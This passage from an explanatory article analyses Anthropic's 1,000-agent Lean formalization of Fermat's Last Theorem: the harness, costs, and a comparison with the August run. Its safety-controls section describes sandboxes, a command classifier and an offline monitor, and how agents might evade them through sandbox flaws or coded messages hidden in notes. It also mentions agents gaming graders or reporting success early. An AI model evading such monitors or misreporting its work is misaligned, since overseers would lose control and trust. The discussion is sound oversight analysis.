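The August agents made steady progress only after they moved to Prove2Me, and a researcher commented on their priorities as they worked. Anthropic removed both the platform and the researcher's comments for the November run. Martin explains that the company wanted to see whether agents running models like Fable 5.2 could reach the same result with general-purpose tools and nobody directing them. Tianyi Peng, one of the post's five authors, had designed Prove2Me with his colleagues and was now helping to test whether agents still needed it.

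Apart from Lean and Mathlib, the agents used tools that many software teams use every day: a shell, a file editor, the version-control system Git and a database. If these were enough to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, a similar setup might also work for jobs that don't involve Lean.

Fabian Gloeckle, whose team formalized the combinatorics textbook, also co-wrote *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel et al., 2026), which took the opposite approach. Its system, AutoformBot, coordinates thousands of agents with purpose-built software that schedules tasks according to which results depend on which. It turned 26 textbooks into a library of 500,000 lines of Lean. A textbook gives the agents the statements to prove, in order, usually with the proofs written out. The November agents had much less guidance and no scheduler.

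### What the agents started with

Anthropic gave the team four things to work from:

- 60 statements to prove, namely Fermat's Last Theorem and 59 intermediate milestones, each with a one-line description in ordinary language;
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the theorem;
- the definitions that the 60 statements use;
- 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved.

The prompt also described the tools and assigned each agent a role. Martin says the team got no other guidance on how to prove the theorem or organize itself.

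Sixty statements are a coarse outline of this proof. The August proof contains 29,511 theorems, or about 490 for each statement on the list, so most of the work of breaking the problem down remained. But the outline settled the milestones near the top of the proof, where a false statement could have wasted the time of hundreds of agents. In August the agents wrote every statement below the goal themselves, and some were false. After August, Anthropic was in a good position to choose milestones that were true and led to the theorem.

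The milestones also let the agents start on all parts of the proof at once. An agent can use Ribet's theorem in a proof while other agents are still proving it, as long as they all agree on its exact statement. The milestones gave the team a way to measure progress too, since a score based only on the final theorem would have stayed at zero until the last hour.

One sentence is enough to identify the route, such as "attach a Frey curve to a counterexample, prove that it is modular, and lower the level to 2, where no suitable form exists." That description rules out the Imperial project's route, which needs modular forms over larger number fields.

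The definitions may have helped more than the sketch. In April, Buzzard saw missing definitions as the main obstacle to AI formalizing the whole proof. For example, nobody can state the milestone that a curve is modular until Lean has a definition of "modular". Fixing the definitions in advance also ensured that agents working on different parts of the proof meant the same thing by the word. If two groups had written their own definitions, someone would have had to prove them equivalent before combining the groups' results.

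It is harder to say how much the 47 lemmas helped. They are a tiny part of the August proof, but a lemma can take three lines to prove or several thousand.

The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up papers or download the August proof. For anything outside the files they started with, they presumably relied on what the model had learned in training.

Nobody sent the November agents instructions once they had started. People helped only beforehand, by choosing what to put in the starting files. In August, by contrast, people supplied one line of Lean and then commented occasionally over 11 days.

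### A separate machine for each agent

Anthropic first tried running many agents on one shared machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. According to Martin, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processor time.

The load on the machine came from what the agents did with the language model's answers, which for this task was mostly compiling Lean. The model itself runs on other computers, which the agents reach through Anthropic's programming interface, the Claude API. Even the large machine that built the August proof would give each of 100 agents slightly less than one processor core and about 5 GiB of memory.

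Some proofs also take far more computation than others, and a failing attempt can use more than a successful one. On a shared machine, one such attempt can use up the memory that other agents need. The operating system then starts shutting programs down, and it may shut down another agent's program instead of the one using the most memory.

For the 1,000-agent run, Anthropic therefore gave each agent a sandbox on its own lightweight virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own memory, disk and processor time, so that a runaway proof attempt could stop only the agent that had started it. All the sandboxes started from the same image, a template that already contained Lean's tools and Mathlib, because the agents had no network connection and could not download them later.

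Each sandbox had a single connection to the outside, a pipe to a program called the gateway. The software that runs the agent's loop was inside the sandbox and the model was outside, so every turn of the loop used this connection:

1. The software in the sandbox sends the gateway a request with what the agent has seen so far.
2. The gateway calls the Claude API and returns the model's response, for example a command to compile a file.
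3. The shell in the sandbox runs the command.
4. The output, perhaps an error message from Lean, goes into the next request.

The gateway also carried requests to the shared Git repository and the shared database. The agents needed both because they ran on 1,000 separate machines and couldn't read each other's files from disk, as agents on a single machine can. They could see only what other agents chose to share.

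### Git for the proofs

The agents kept their Lean files and plans in a Git repository. Git records the history of files and lets several versions, called branches, exist side by side. Each agent had its own branch, where it could leave a proof unfinished or broken without affecting the others. The main branch held the team's shared work. To add a proof to it, an agent opened a merge request, a proposal to combine the changes on its branch with the main branch.

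If two agents change the same lines, Git reports a conflict and someone has to resolve it. Conflicts that Git doesn't detect are more awkward. If two agents each add a lemma called `frey_aux` in different files, both files compile and Git merges the branches. But a third file that imports both will fail, because Lean doesn't allow two theorems with the same name. Agents could avoid this particular problem by agreeing on names, but in November they had to come up with such rules themselves.

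Recompiling also took computing time. Prove2Me had limited this by keeping statements and proofs in separate files, but Git doesn't require that. An agent that fetched a new version of the main branch might have to recompile much of it on its own small machine, while hundreds of other agents might be doing the same. The team could reduce recompiling by dividing the code sensibly into files, as human programmers do.

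For each of the 60 statements, an agent had to write a proof, check it with Lean in its own sandbox, and submit it to the main branch, where a grader checked it again. The second check matters because a proof may compile in the agent's sandbox only because of a file that the agent forgot to submit. A grader must also check that the statement is still the one on the list and that neither the proof nor anything it depends on contains `sorry`. Otherwise, an agent could pass by proving an easier statement or leaving part of the proof unfinished.

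### A database for the tasks and notes

Git works well for finished files but badly for a list that changes every second. If another agent has published to a branch since an agent last fetched it, Git rejects that agent's change, and the agent has to fetch the new version and try again. If the team had kept its task list in a Git file and each of the 1,000 agents had updated it every ten minutes, there would have been a new version every 0.6 seconds, and many agents would have spent their time retrying.

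The harness therefore included a database that every agent could reach from its shell. It ran on Postgres, a widely used database program, and held instructions, tasks and notes. The agents used it to claim tasks, share what they had learned and record finished work. Martin gives three reasons for choosing this kind of database: it can organize almost any sort of information, it can handle 1,000 agents writing at once, and Claude already knows SQL, the language used to give it commands.

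The second reason depends on transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that the database treats as a unit. Without transactions, two helpers could look at the task list at the same moment and both see that task 1707 is open. Each would write its own name beside the task, the second name would overwrite the first, and both helpers would start proving the same lemma.

A helper can avoid this by putting the check and the claim into one command. The table and the numbers here are invented:

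```sql
UPDATE tasks
SET    status = 'claimed', owner = 'helper-412'
WHERE  id = 1707 AND status = 'open';
```

If two helpers send this command at the same time, each with its own name, Postgres lets one change the row and makes the other wait. It then rechecks the condition for the second helper and changes nothing, because the task is no longer open. The second helper sees in the reply that zero rows were updated, so it knows to look for another task.

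Transactions are also all or nothing. Suppose an agent splits a task into three smaller ones and marks the original as waiting for them. If the agent's machine fails after it has added only two, the database discards the whole change, so no task is left waiting for one that doesn't exist.

A database can prevent two agents from claiming the same row, but it can't detect that two rows describe the same lemma in different words. Such duplication had plagued the attempts before Prove2Me, and in November the agents had to avoid it by reading each other's notes. Prove2Me also marked a card as proved only after compiling its proof, whereas an agent can write "finished" in an ordinary database table without any such check. The grader independently checked the 60 listed statements, but an agent that wanted to be sure of any of the many smaller lemmas beneath them had to compile the code itself.

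If a helper claims a task and then gets stuck, the row still shows the task as taken until someone changes it. People who run such task lists usually add a time limit, after which anyone may take over the task.

### One lead and 999 helpers

Anthropic imposed only a hierarchy on the team. In the prompt, it told one agent, the lead, to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999, the helpers. It told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The agents did not choose to have a lead, although Numerama's social media summary of Imperatrice's article describes them as organizing themselves. The article is right that no human directed them.

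In a hierarchy with one lead and 999 helpers, the lead can become a bottleneck. The lead had 60 statements to hand out, about one for every 17 helpers, so it had to divide nearly all of them before most of the team had anything to do. It also had to be available for questions. If each helper had asked just one during the 28.7 hours, the lead would have received one every 103 seconds on average. The shared database could reduce the number of questions, because a helper that found a clear description of its task there would not need to ask.

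Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do, has experimented with how much structure to prescribe. It gave several swarms of agents 12 hours each to build a browser-based text fantasy game. As in the Fermat run, each agent had its own virtual machine and the agents shared a repository, but these agents had a forum for messages. The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work with each other. Another specified which types of teams to form. The November prompt falls somewhere between these two, since it specified who was in charge and left the rest to the agents.

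The red team found coordination much harder on projects whose parts depend on each other, as they do in large pieces of software. A proof also has many dependencies, but they are unusually simple because an agent that uses a lemma needs only its exact statement. Someone can later replace the lemma's proof, and everything built on the statement remains valid. In a game, a change to how the characters carry their belongings may affect the shops, the fights and the saved games, and nobody has a complete list of what depends on it. Martin calls the Fermat proof a good task for a team of agents because people can split it up, and the result may not extend to work that is harder to split.

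According to Martin, the harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of how much time it had left, each urging it to carry on. If they were evenly spaced, the lead received one about every hour and a half. An agent's loop can end simply because the model decides it has done enough, and if the lead had stopped early, the helpers would have lost their source of new work. In August, people had sometimes offered encouragement, and they had also told the agents that the Jacobian was a high priority and that Mazur's theorem should be done soon. In November, the reminders provided the encouragement, but the lead had to set priorities itself.

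### One statement from assignment to grading

The following example is invented, including the mathematics the agents choose, but it uses only tools that the team had. Suppose that one of the 60 statements is the last step of the classical argument, which says that every cusp form of weight 2 and level 2 is zero. In Lean, after a few lines of setup, it might look like this:

```lean
theorem no_form_at_level_two (f : CuspForm (Gamma0 2) 2) : f = 0 := by
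  sorry
```

The usual proof computes the number of holes in the surface X₀(2), but then someone would have to construct the surface in Lean. The lead looks for a way around this. Applying the symmetries of level 1 to f produces three functions, f itself and two others. The same symmetries only rearrange these three, so their product has level 1, and its weight is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The lead writes three tasks into the database:

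1. Prove that the product of the three functions is a cusp form of level 1 and weight 6.
2. Prove that every cusp form g of level 1 and weight 6 is zero.
3. Deduce that f is zero.

It assigns the first task to helper 412, which claims it with a command like the one above. The helper fetches the main branch, writes a proof and compiles it. Lean rejects the proof because the helper has assumed that all three functions are series in powers of q, whereas two of them are series in powers of √q. Multiplying those two cancels the odd powers of √q, but this needs its own proof. The helper adds one, compiles the file without errors, and opens a merge request. It also leaves a note about √q in the database for anyone working on similar functions.

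Helper 77 has meanwhile taken the second task. It uses a well-known cusp form of level 1 and weight 12,

Δ = q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴ ⋯

which is never zero for any τ. The quotient g²/Δ has level 1 and weight 12 − 12 = 0, and the only modular forms of that kind are constants. Since g has no constant term, the series for g² starts at q² or later, while the series for Δ starts at q. The quotient therefore has no constant term either, so it is zero, and so is g.

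Helper 530 can start the third task before the other two helpers finish. It copies the statements of their lemmas and puts `sorry` in place of the proofs. If the product of the three functions is zero everywhere, complex analysis shows that one of the three must be zero everywhere. Each of them is f with a symmetry applied, so f is zero as well. When the first two lemmas reach the main branch, helper 530 imports them, deletes its placeholders and recompiles everything.

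It then opens its own merge request. Once the proof is on the main branch, the grader checks it, and the helper records the statement as finished. If helper 530 had left one placeholder in the proof, a grader that lists the axioms would have found `sorryAx` among them and rejected it.

### Three layers of safety controls

Lean's kernel rejects bad proofs, but it can't stop an agent with a shell from deleting files or trying to reach other machines, and 1,000 agents have many more opportunities to do this than one. Martin writes that no single layer of defense is enough to contain such a team, so the experiment combined three: the sandboxes, a check on each action before it ran, and a review afterwards.

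The gateway was the only way out of the sandboxes, so agents had to communicate through the repository and the database, both of which Anthropic could inspect. To communicate secretly, the agents would have had to exploit a flaw in the sandbox or the gateway, or hide coded messages in ordinary-looking notes.

The second layer was a classifier that checked every shell command and file edit before it took effect, presumably sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable. Edits need checking because a harmless-looking command can run a harmful file. Even a Lean file can be harmful, because Lean is a full programming language and code in a file can run while Lean is compiling it. An agent that compiled another agent's file might therefore also run that agent's code in its own sandbox.

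People could not have checked the agents' commands by hand. If each agent had run one command a minute, the team would have run about 1.7 million in 28.7 hours. Even a classifier that wrongly stopped only one harmless command in 10,000 would have interrupted the agents about 170 times.

The third layer, an offline monitor, reviewed each of the team's actions separately from the live check. An offline review doesn't delay the agents, so it can spend longer on each action and consider it alongside earlier ones. This could reveal a plan whose steps look innocent individually, or one divided among several agents.

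Martin concludes that teams like this one can pursue ambitious goals "within carefully designed safety boundaries". The run is good evidence that the controls left the agents enough freedom to do the work. It is weaker evidence that the controls would hold against agents trying to get out, because agents formalizing a theorem have nearly everything they need in the sandbox and so have little reason to try. The main exception was the finished August proof on the public internet. The sandbox had no network connection, so the agents could not have copied the proof even if the classifier and the monitor had missed the attempt.

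## November 2026: what the 1,000 agents produced, and how it compares with August

After 28.7 hours, the team had a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Martin, the agents wrote one third as many output tokens as in the first formalization in August, and the finished proof is one seventh as long. That works out to about two billion output tokens and, if Martin measures length in lines, about 1.9 million lines of Lean. For comparison, Mathlib had 2.25 million lines in April.

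The grader checked 60 statements on the main branch, including the final theorem, so the result doesn't depend on the agents' claim to have finished. The August proof also had an outside check, in which Kevin Buzzard compiled the public code and ran comparator on it. No outsider seems to have reported doing the same for the November proof, though this matters less now that the theorem already had a formal proof. Outside readers could still learn from the code whether the agents found shorter arguments or wrote the same ones with less repetition.

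Repetition probably accounts for a good part of the difference. According to Xena, the August proof has over 13.4 million lines. About 2.5 million of these are generated boilerplate, and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere. Removing both would leave between 8 and 9 million lines, still more than four times the length of the November proof. But those remaining lines include near-copies, such as the same lemma with its variables renamed. In an ordinary Git repository, an agent can import any lemma on the main branch, including the small ones that the August agents often proved again. Abandoned work explains very little of the difference, because the August proof used more than 97% of the theorems its agents proved.

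A shorter proof is easier to recheck and keep up to date. The August proof takes almost six hours to build. At the same speed per line, the November proof would take about 50 minutes.

### The two runs side by side

The table combines the published figures with some simple arithmetic. It counts the August run as 11 full days, or 264 hours.

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
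| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git, a database and one lead agent |
| Human comments during the run | Occasional | None |
| Statements supplied | 1 | 60 |
| Time | 264 hours | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Tokens per second, whole team | 6,300 | 19,400 |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 1.9 million |
| Tokens per line | 460 | 1,100 |
| Output tokens at Fable 5.2's list price | $240,000 | $80,000 |

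The November run finished about nine times as fast as the August run, because the agents needed to write only about a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast.

The second factor is surprisingly small. Anthropic says only that there were "dozens" of agents in August. If that means fewer than 100, the November team was more than ten times as large, and each August agent must have averaged more than 60 tokens a second. Each November agent wrote about two million tokens, averaging 19 a second. Either the August agents often made several requests to the model at once, or the November agents spent much of their time not writing. For example, an agent writes nothing while Lean compiles a file, and each November agent had only its own lightweight virtual machine to compile on. A helper also writes little while it waits for the lead to give it a task.

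The November run finished sooner than the August run but used more agent-hours. In November, 1,000 agents worked for 28.7 hours, or 28,700 agent-hours. Even 99 agents working for August's 11 days would have used only about 26,100.

Large teams generally run into this problem, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose that 5% of a job cannot be shared out. However many workers there are, that 5% takes as long as it would take one worker, so the whole job can never go more than 20 times as fast. With n workers, the speedup is

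1 / (0.05 + 0.95/n)

which is 14.5 for 50 workers and 19.6 for 1,000. Adding 950 workers would then make the job only about a third faster. The 5% is invented, and nobody has published the real share for this proof. It is probably small while agents are proving lemmas, since an agent can use a lemma before anyone has proved it. It could be larger at the beginning, when the lead has to divide the problem, and at the end, when everyone is waiting for the last hard lemma.

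The November agents also wrote more than twice as many tokens per finished line as in August, partly because software, not the model, generated the August boilerplate. Without those lines, the August figure rises from 460 to about 550 tokens per line, which is still only half of November's. The remaining tokens must have gone into reasoning, notes to other agents, failed proofs and code that the agents later replaced. A low total is compatible with more tokens per line if the agents put more effort into a more compact proof.

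### What it cost

Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so two billion tokens cost $80,000. They would cost twice that in the model's optional fast mode, which writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. Anthropic never sold the August model, but its six billion tokens would cost $240,000 at the same price. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new model is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, so at the prices of the time, the August run would probably have cost more than three times as much as the November one.

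These figures leave out input, the text that the model reads. Every request includes what the agent has seen so far, so much of the input repeats the previous request. Input costs $8 per million tokens, a fifth of the price of output, so it makes up most of the bill once an agent reads more than five tokens for each one it writes.

Agents usually read far more than that. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that 16 Claude agents had read about two billion tokens and written 140 million while building a compiler for the programming language C, a ratio of 14 to 1. At that ratio, the Fermat team would have read about 29 billion tokens, which would cost about $230,000 and bring the total to $310,000. Discounts for repeated text would lower the total, and agents that kept more text in view would raise it. This doesn't include the cost of 1,000 virtual machines.

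The same calculation for August gives about $930,000. Buzzard had wondered whether Anthropic spent more than the £1 million he has for five years. Anthropic spent somewhat less by this estimate, but the assumptions are too rough to be sure.

In April, Buzzard had calculated that a full formalization would take about a month and cost less than half a million dollars, but he didn't believe the result because Mathlib lacked the definitions. Compared with the November run, his cost estimate looks about right, and his time estimate was about 25 times too long. However, Anthropic supplied the main definitions for that run, so the agents no longer had to come up with them.

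### How much of the speedup came from the model

The model, the number of agents, the harness and the starting material all changed between the August and November runs, so comparing the two runs cannot show how much any one change contributed.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. If the August agents had done the same work 30% faster, and nothing else had held them up, they would have needed eight and a half days instead of 11. The new model may also need to write less. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that in Anthropic's tests Fable 5.2 completed difficult tasks at medium effort with fewer tokens than Fable 5.1. These results cannot be used to calculate the reduction here, because the tasks were different and the August model was only roughly comparable to Fable 5.1.

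The starting material certainly helped, because knowing which intermediate results will work prevents many wrong turns, but how much it helped is unknown. The August agents had to find their own intermediate statements, and some of these were false. For November, people who could consult a finished formalization chose the milestones, definitions and lemmas.

This changes what we can infer from the 28.7 hours about the next big theorem, because nobody will have a formal proof of it to take milestones from. If agents have to find the milestones themselves, August is the better guide. If mathematicians write them, as they do in the Imperial project's blueprint, the agents start from a position more like November's, but the time spent writing the blueprint should then count too.

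Neither run's time includes the preparation. The 11 days leave out the failed attempts before Prove2Me, and the 28.7 hours leave out the earlier runs with 100 agents on a shared machine. Teams usually, and reasonably, report the time of the attempt that worked, but repeating the work from scratch would probably take longer.

One successful run is enough to show that agents can produce the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them, at least when they start from a list of milestones. This conclusion doesn't require a controlled comparison, because it doesn't depend on what made the run faster.

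Giving Fable 5.2 the same 60 statements and the same number of agents, with and without Prove2Me, would show what the platform contributes. Keeping the November harness but supplying only the final theorem would show what the milestones contribute. The second experiment would be more interesting. The milestones were a convenience if the team could succeed without them in two or three days, and essential if it would lose track of the project, as the early teams had before August.

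### The 26% reported for Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, reportedly reached only 26% on the same task. If Anthropic gave it the same harness, files, time and number of agents, then only the model changed, and this comparison is much better evidence of the model's effect than the comparison with August.

The 26% may not be the share of the 60 statements that the agents proved, because no whole number of statements rounds to 26%. Proving 15 would give 25%, and proving 16 would give 26.7%, which rounds to 27%. To get 26%, someone must have rounded down, averaged several runs, or weighted some statements more than others.

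Even the simple percentage of statements proved would be a poor measure of how close a team came to proving the theorem. The milestones presumably differ greatly in difficulty, and a team will tend to finish the easy ones first. The score can also understate progress, because a grader that rejects any proof that depends on a `sorry` will reject Ribet's theorem until the last lemma it needs is proved. An hour before the end of the August run, a score based on such milestones would have shown neither Ribet's theorem nor modularity lifting as proved. So Opus 5.5 may have been closer to a full proof than 26% suggests, or further from one if it proved only the easiest milestones.

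A large gap between the two models on this task would fit what users report. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds Fable 5.2 not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and worse for editing text, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. He sees the same pattern in the benchmarks. Some show hardly any gain over Opus 5.5, but he singles out the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects to complete, as one that shows a larger one.

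Small differences in reliability can become large ones over a long task. Suppose a team needs all 60 milestones and has a 98% chance of proving each, independently of the others. Its chance of proving them all is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. If its chance for each were 99.9%, its chance of proving them all would be 94%. Real agents can try again after a failure, which makes long tasks more forgiving than this calculation suggests, but only if they notice the failure. In Lean, they always notice when a proof is wrong, but they may not notice when a plan is wrong.

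### Whether the model had seen the August proof

Anthropic published the August code on 4 September, about two months before it released Fable 5.2. The sandboxes prevented the agents from downloading this code, but the model may already have learned from it in training, since training data often includes public code.

Going by the dates, the model could have been trained on the August proof. The public code may have come too late, because companies normally collect most of a model's training text well before release and the agents ran on an early version. But Anthropic had the proof from 17 August, more than two weeks before it published the code. Companies also keep training a model after the main stage, often on tasks whose answers a program can check, and Lean proofs suit this well. Anthropic could have used the August theorems as exercises without including the published files, though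 nothing public shows that it did.

Even if the model had seen the August proof, it probably didn't recite it. Models mostly memorize passages that occur many times in their training data, and few of the proof's 13 million lines would. The November proof is also much shorter. The plan might carry over, such as which lemmas lead to Mazur's theorem or which definition of a modular curve is easiest to use in Lean. That knowledge would be valuable, since much of the difficulty in August was finding statements that were true and fitted together.

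Unusual choices that the two proofs share could help show whether the November agents remembered the August proof. For example, the August agents followed Mazur's 1977 argument instead of the 1978 one that people usually cite. If the November agents did too, and the milestones left them free to choose, this would suggest that they remembered it. But the two proofs would resemble each other in any case, because Anthropic openly gave the team definitions and lemmas from August. A better test would be a theorem of similar difficulty that nobody had formalized before the model's training ended.

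Help from either the starting files or memory would make November a second attempt at the same problem, and second attempts are normally faster. Which of the two it was therefore matters little for judging what the agents can do in practice.

### A toy experiment and a product launch

Martin twice calls the run a toy experiment. The term fits, since its designers already knew the problem was solvable and picked it because it splits up well. Anthropic's launch announcement, by contrast, opens with a list of what the new models did during testing, where "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours" comes after three working electronic devices and two open problems in black hole physics. The sentence is accurate, including the word "formalized", but someone who reads only this list could easily assume that the agents started from Wiles's paper. They also would not learn that Anthropic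 had needed 11 days for the first formalization, which supplied some of the material for the second.

Outside commentators mostly treated the run as part of the launch. Imperatrice calls it a show of strength in a race with OpenAI and others. The article was shared on social media with the question of who should get the credit if an AI one day solves a great mathematical problem. That question is easier to answer for this run, because the credit for the argument belongs to Wiles and the mathematicians he built on.

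The summary of 凤凰网's second article mentions a more cynical view, that Anthropic stages such demonstrations to raise expectations about its value. 余 likewise says the launch came before the company's planned stock market listing. Anthropic had a commercial motive, which is a reason to ask what its comparisons leave out. But it is not a reason to doubt the proof, because the result of Lean's kernel check doesn't depend on who sells the model.

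The ifeng article also reports an industry view that competition is shifting from models to applications and harnesses. The Fermat runs give this view mixed support. In August, changing the harness turned failure into success, whereas in November a team managed with tools that any software company has. But the November harness still took considerable engineering, including a separate machine for each agent, a gateway and monitoring. A company could reuse it for other work instead of designing a new platform for each subject.

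For most work, running a thousand copies of the most expensive model would waste money. According to the article, some developers consider Fable 5.2 poor value for programming, and Anthropic advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most coding and office tasks.

### Other large teams of agents

Formalization suits a large team unusually well because it splits into lemmas with exact statements, and Lean can check each proof. Other large agent projects of 2026 were harder to split and check.

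Carlini's 16 agents could divide the work on their compiler fairly well while they had a test suite with many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different failing test. Compiling the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, was in effect one enormous test. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so having 16 of them no longer helped. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for bugs in different files.

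This turned one large test into many small ones, much as the 59 milestones did for Fermat's Last Theorem. A person made both divisions, and each relied on a finished example of what the agents were trying to build (the August proof for Fermat's Last Theorem and GCC for the compiler).

The software company Cursor also found that hierarchy helped. In January 2026 it described how hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed work through a shared file, which they locked while using it. Agents held the locks for too long, and 20 of them got through only as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor got better results when it made some agents planners and others workers. Anthropic's lead and helpers follow the same pattern, and they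 avoid long waits for locks because claiming a task in the database takes only an instant.

The closest match in size is the operating system that Anthropic presented together with Fable 5.2. According to 余, the company's engineers asked the model to design a prototype. Starting from an empty folder, it directed more than 1,000 other agents, called subagents, for eight days without a break as they wrote, tested and reviewed the code. The result starts up on a laptop and has its own kernel (the core program of an operating system), drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen, an installer and a built-in Claude.

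That took almost seven times as long as the Fermat proof, with about as many agents. The two jobs are too different for the ratio to mean much, but the operating system is in some ways a better example for ordinary software, because nobody gave the agents 59 correct milestones and the parts depend on each other in ways that can't be stated briefly. For example, if the disk driver occasionally writes a block late, the file storage may lose data, even though each passes its own tests.

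It is also much harder to tell when an operating system is finished. One that starts on one laptop may not start on another, and a login screen that accepts the right password every time may still let in someone who types a very long wrong one. Agents can test for such faults and review each other's code, but no program can certify that they have found them all, and an agent that reports success too early may go unnoticed. In the Fermat run, the proof checker would have rejected that agent's work.

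## September to December 2026: what changed for the people formalizing mathematics

Kevin Buzzard was at a music festival in Wales when Anthropic emailed him about the August proof. He didn't know the sender and assumed it was a crank. He read the email after he got home, when his son, who works at Anthropic, phoned and told him to check his inbox, according to 凤凰网's *拥抱AI后，他是世界上最快乐的数学家* (2026), which draws on a New York Magazine profile. Some people at the company had feared he would be angry because the agents had gone well past what his five-year grant promised. He told them to go ahead and publish. His son's job is relevant to Buzzard's praise, but it doesn't affect his check of the proof, which anyone with a big enough computer can repeat.

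Buzzard thought the formalization followed the early literature and added no new mathematics to it, but its speed excited him. He wrote on Xena that if agents can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, people will start to formalize new research as it appears, and machines will go through older papers and flag incomplete arguments.

He has worried about those older papers for years. A proof in the Langlands program often runs to more than a hundred pages and cites a dozen others just as long, and 凤凰网 reports that he came to see this as a game of telephone. About nine years ago he stopped looking for new theorems and turned to Lean. The August result is only mild evidence on whether he was right to worry, because the run didn't test papers that hardly anyone has read. Number theorists have studied Wiles's proof and its sources for three decades, so a serious error there would have been a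 surprise.

### What the Imperial project still has to do

Buzzard had promised his funder that he would reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s. The agents went further and also proved those older results in the cases they needed. But they took the 1990s route, so the reduction of the modern proof remains to be done. They did nothing towards his other two promises, the additions to Mathlib and the document for exploring the modern proof. Buzzard calls the document perhaps the most important of the three, and guesses that Anthropic won't write it because the company will feel its job is done.

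*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in October that Buzzard had no intention of stopping his project, and in December 凤凰网 described his aims as a readable proof and more additions to Mathlib. His statements since September fit the plan he set out in April. The reduction has lost some of its value as a certificate, since a proof without its assumptions now exists, but the definitions and the document are worth as much as before.

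His blog has since published an example of what the document might look like. In *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics*, Dong, Guan and colleagues (2026) present a prototype for the Weil conjectures, theorems about how many solutions equations have over finite number systems. Their website gives the proof at several levels of detail, so a reader can start with the overall strategy and follow any step down to the rigorous argument.

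They explain the need for the upper levels with a fact from probability. If X and Y are independent, then

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y)

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. The proof is a few lines of algebra, but mathematicians remember the fact because it resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with independence in place of the right angle. A Lean proof needs only the algebra. Dong and colleagues expect AI to make this kind of exposition less work, so Buzzard may finish his document sooner even if Anthropic takes no interest in it.

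### The two projects compared

| | Imperial project | August proof |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Reusable definitions and a proof people can explore | A complete formal proof |
| Route | Modern, through potential modularity | Wiles's, as explained in 1995 |
| Assumptions | Theorems known by the end of the 1980s | Lean's three standard axioms |
| State | Unfinished | Finished |
| Help for readers | A blueprint in ordinary prose | Web pages and a written walk-through |
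| Generality | General definitions, meant for Mathlib | The cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs |
| Upkeep | The Mathlib community maintains the parts it accepts | One update of Lean and Mathlib changed 7,620 files |

The August proof is better for anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because Buzzard's reduction, even when finished, will still depend on a list of older theorems that a skeptic could doubt. But a number theorist who wants to state a new theorem about automorphic forms in Lean will get more from the Imperial definitions, because the agents tailored theirs to one argument.

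The machine work also owes something to the human work, since the agents borrowed from the Imperial blueprint and code.

### Why Mathlib would not take the code

Anthropic acknowledges that the August code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". One reason is that Mathlib's maintainers prefer theorems general enough to serve many later users, which is why the library states Fermat's equation for every semiring, not just the whole numbers. The agents proved Ribet's theorem only as far as the Frey curve required. A reviewer would want the general theorem, which would take more work to prove.

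Mathlib's maintainers also expect contributors to explain their definitions in comments and to name lemmas so that other people can guess their statements. The code published in August doesn't meet either expectation.

Someone then has to review it. The Next Web reports that Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, said the library does not currently accept reviews by AI. Human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most AI-written submissions they receive are poor. In September, Mathlib had about 3,000 open proposals for changes, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. At its average rate of growth so far, the library would take 50 years to add the August proof and more than seven to add the much shorter November one.

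In February Commelin and colleagues had discussed AI-written code on the Lean forum. One argument was that AI systems tend to produce code that looks useful and polished, so reviewers can learn little from its appearance. The proposed rule was that other projects should use the code heavily before Mathlib adopts it. This seems right to me for a library, because tidy code from a person is at least a sign of care.

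Under a rule mentioned in the same discussion, Mathlib does not accept a proof that P implies Q if P is already a known theorem. Buzzard's reduction of Fermat's Last Theorem to theorems of the 1980s has this form, so it would also have to stay outside Mathlib. The definitions and general lemmas he develops for it can go in.

Some people are unsure whether a library needs such high standards. Someone opened another February thread on the forum used by Commelin and colleagues by asking what would go wrong if AI maintained a copy of Mathlib and kept adding badly written proofs. They had no coherent argument against it. Chris Birkbeck, one of the regular-primes team, replied that experiments with Claude Code had made him start to think something like this was possible.

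One compromise is a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, called "merely true", to divert AI-written contributions to a separate library. The blogger thequantummilkman discusses it in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. One library of AI-generated Lean code, Tau Ceti, already exists, and *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) lists it beside Mathlib among the main projects.

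### What people could still use

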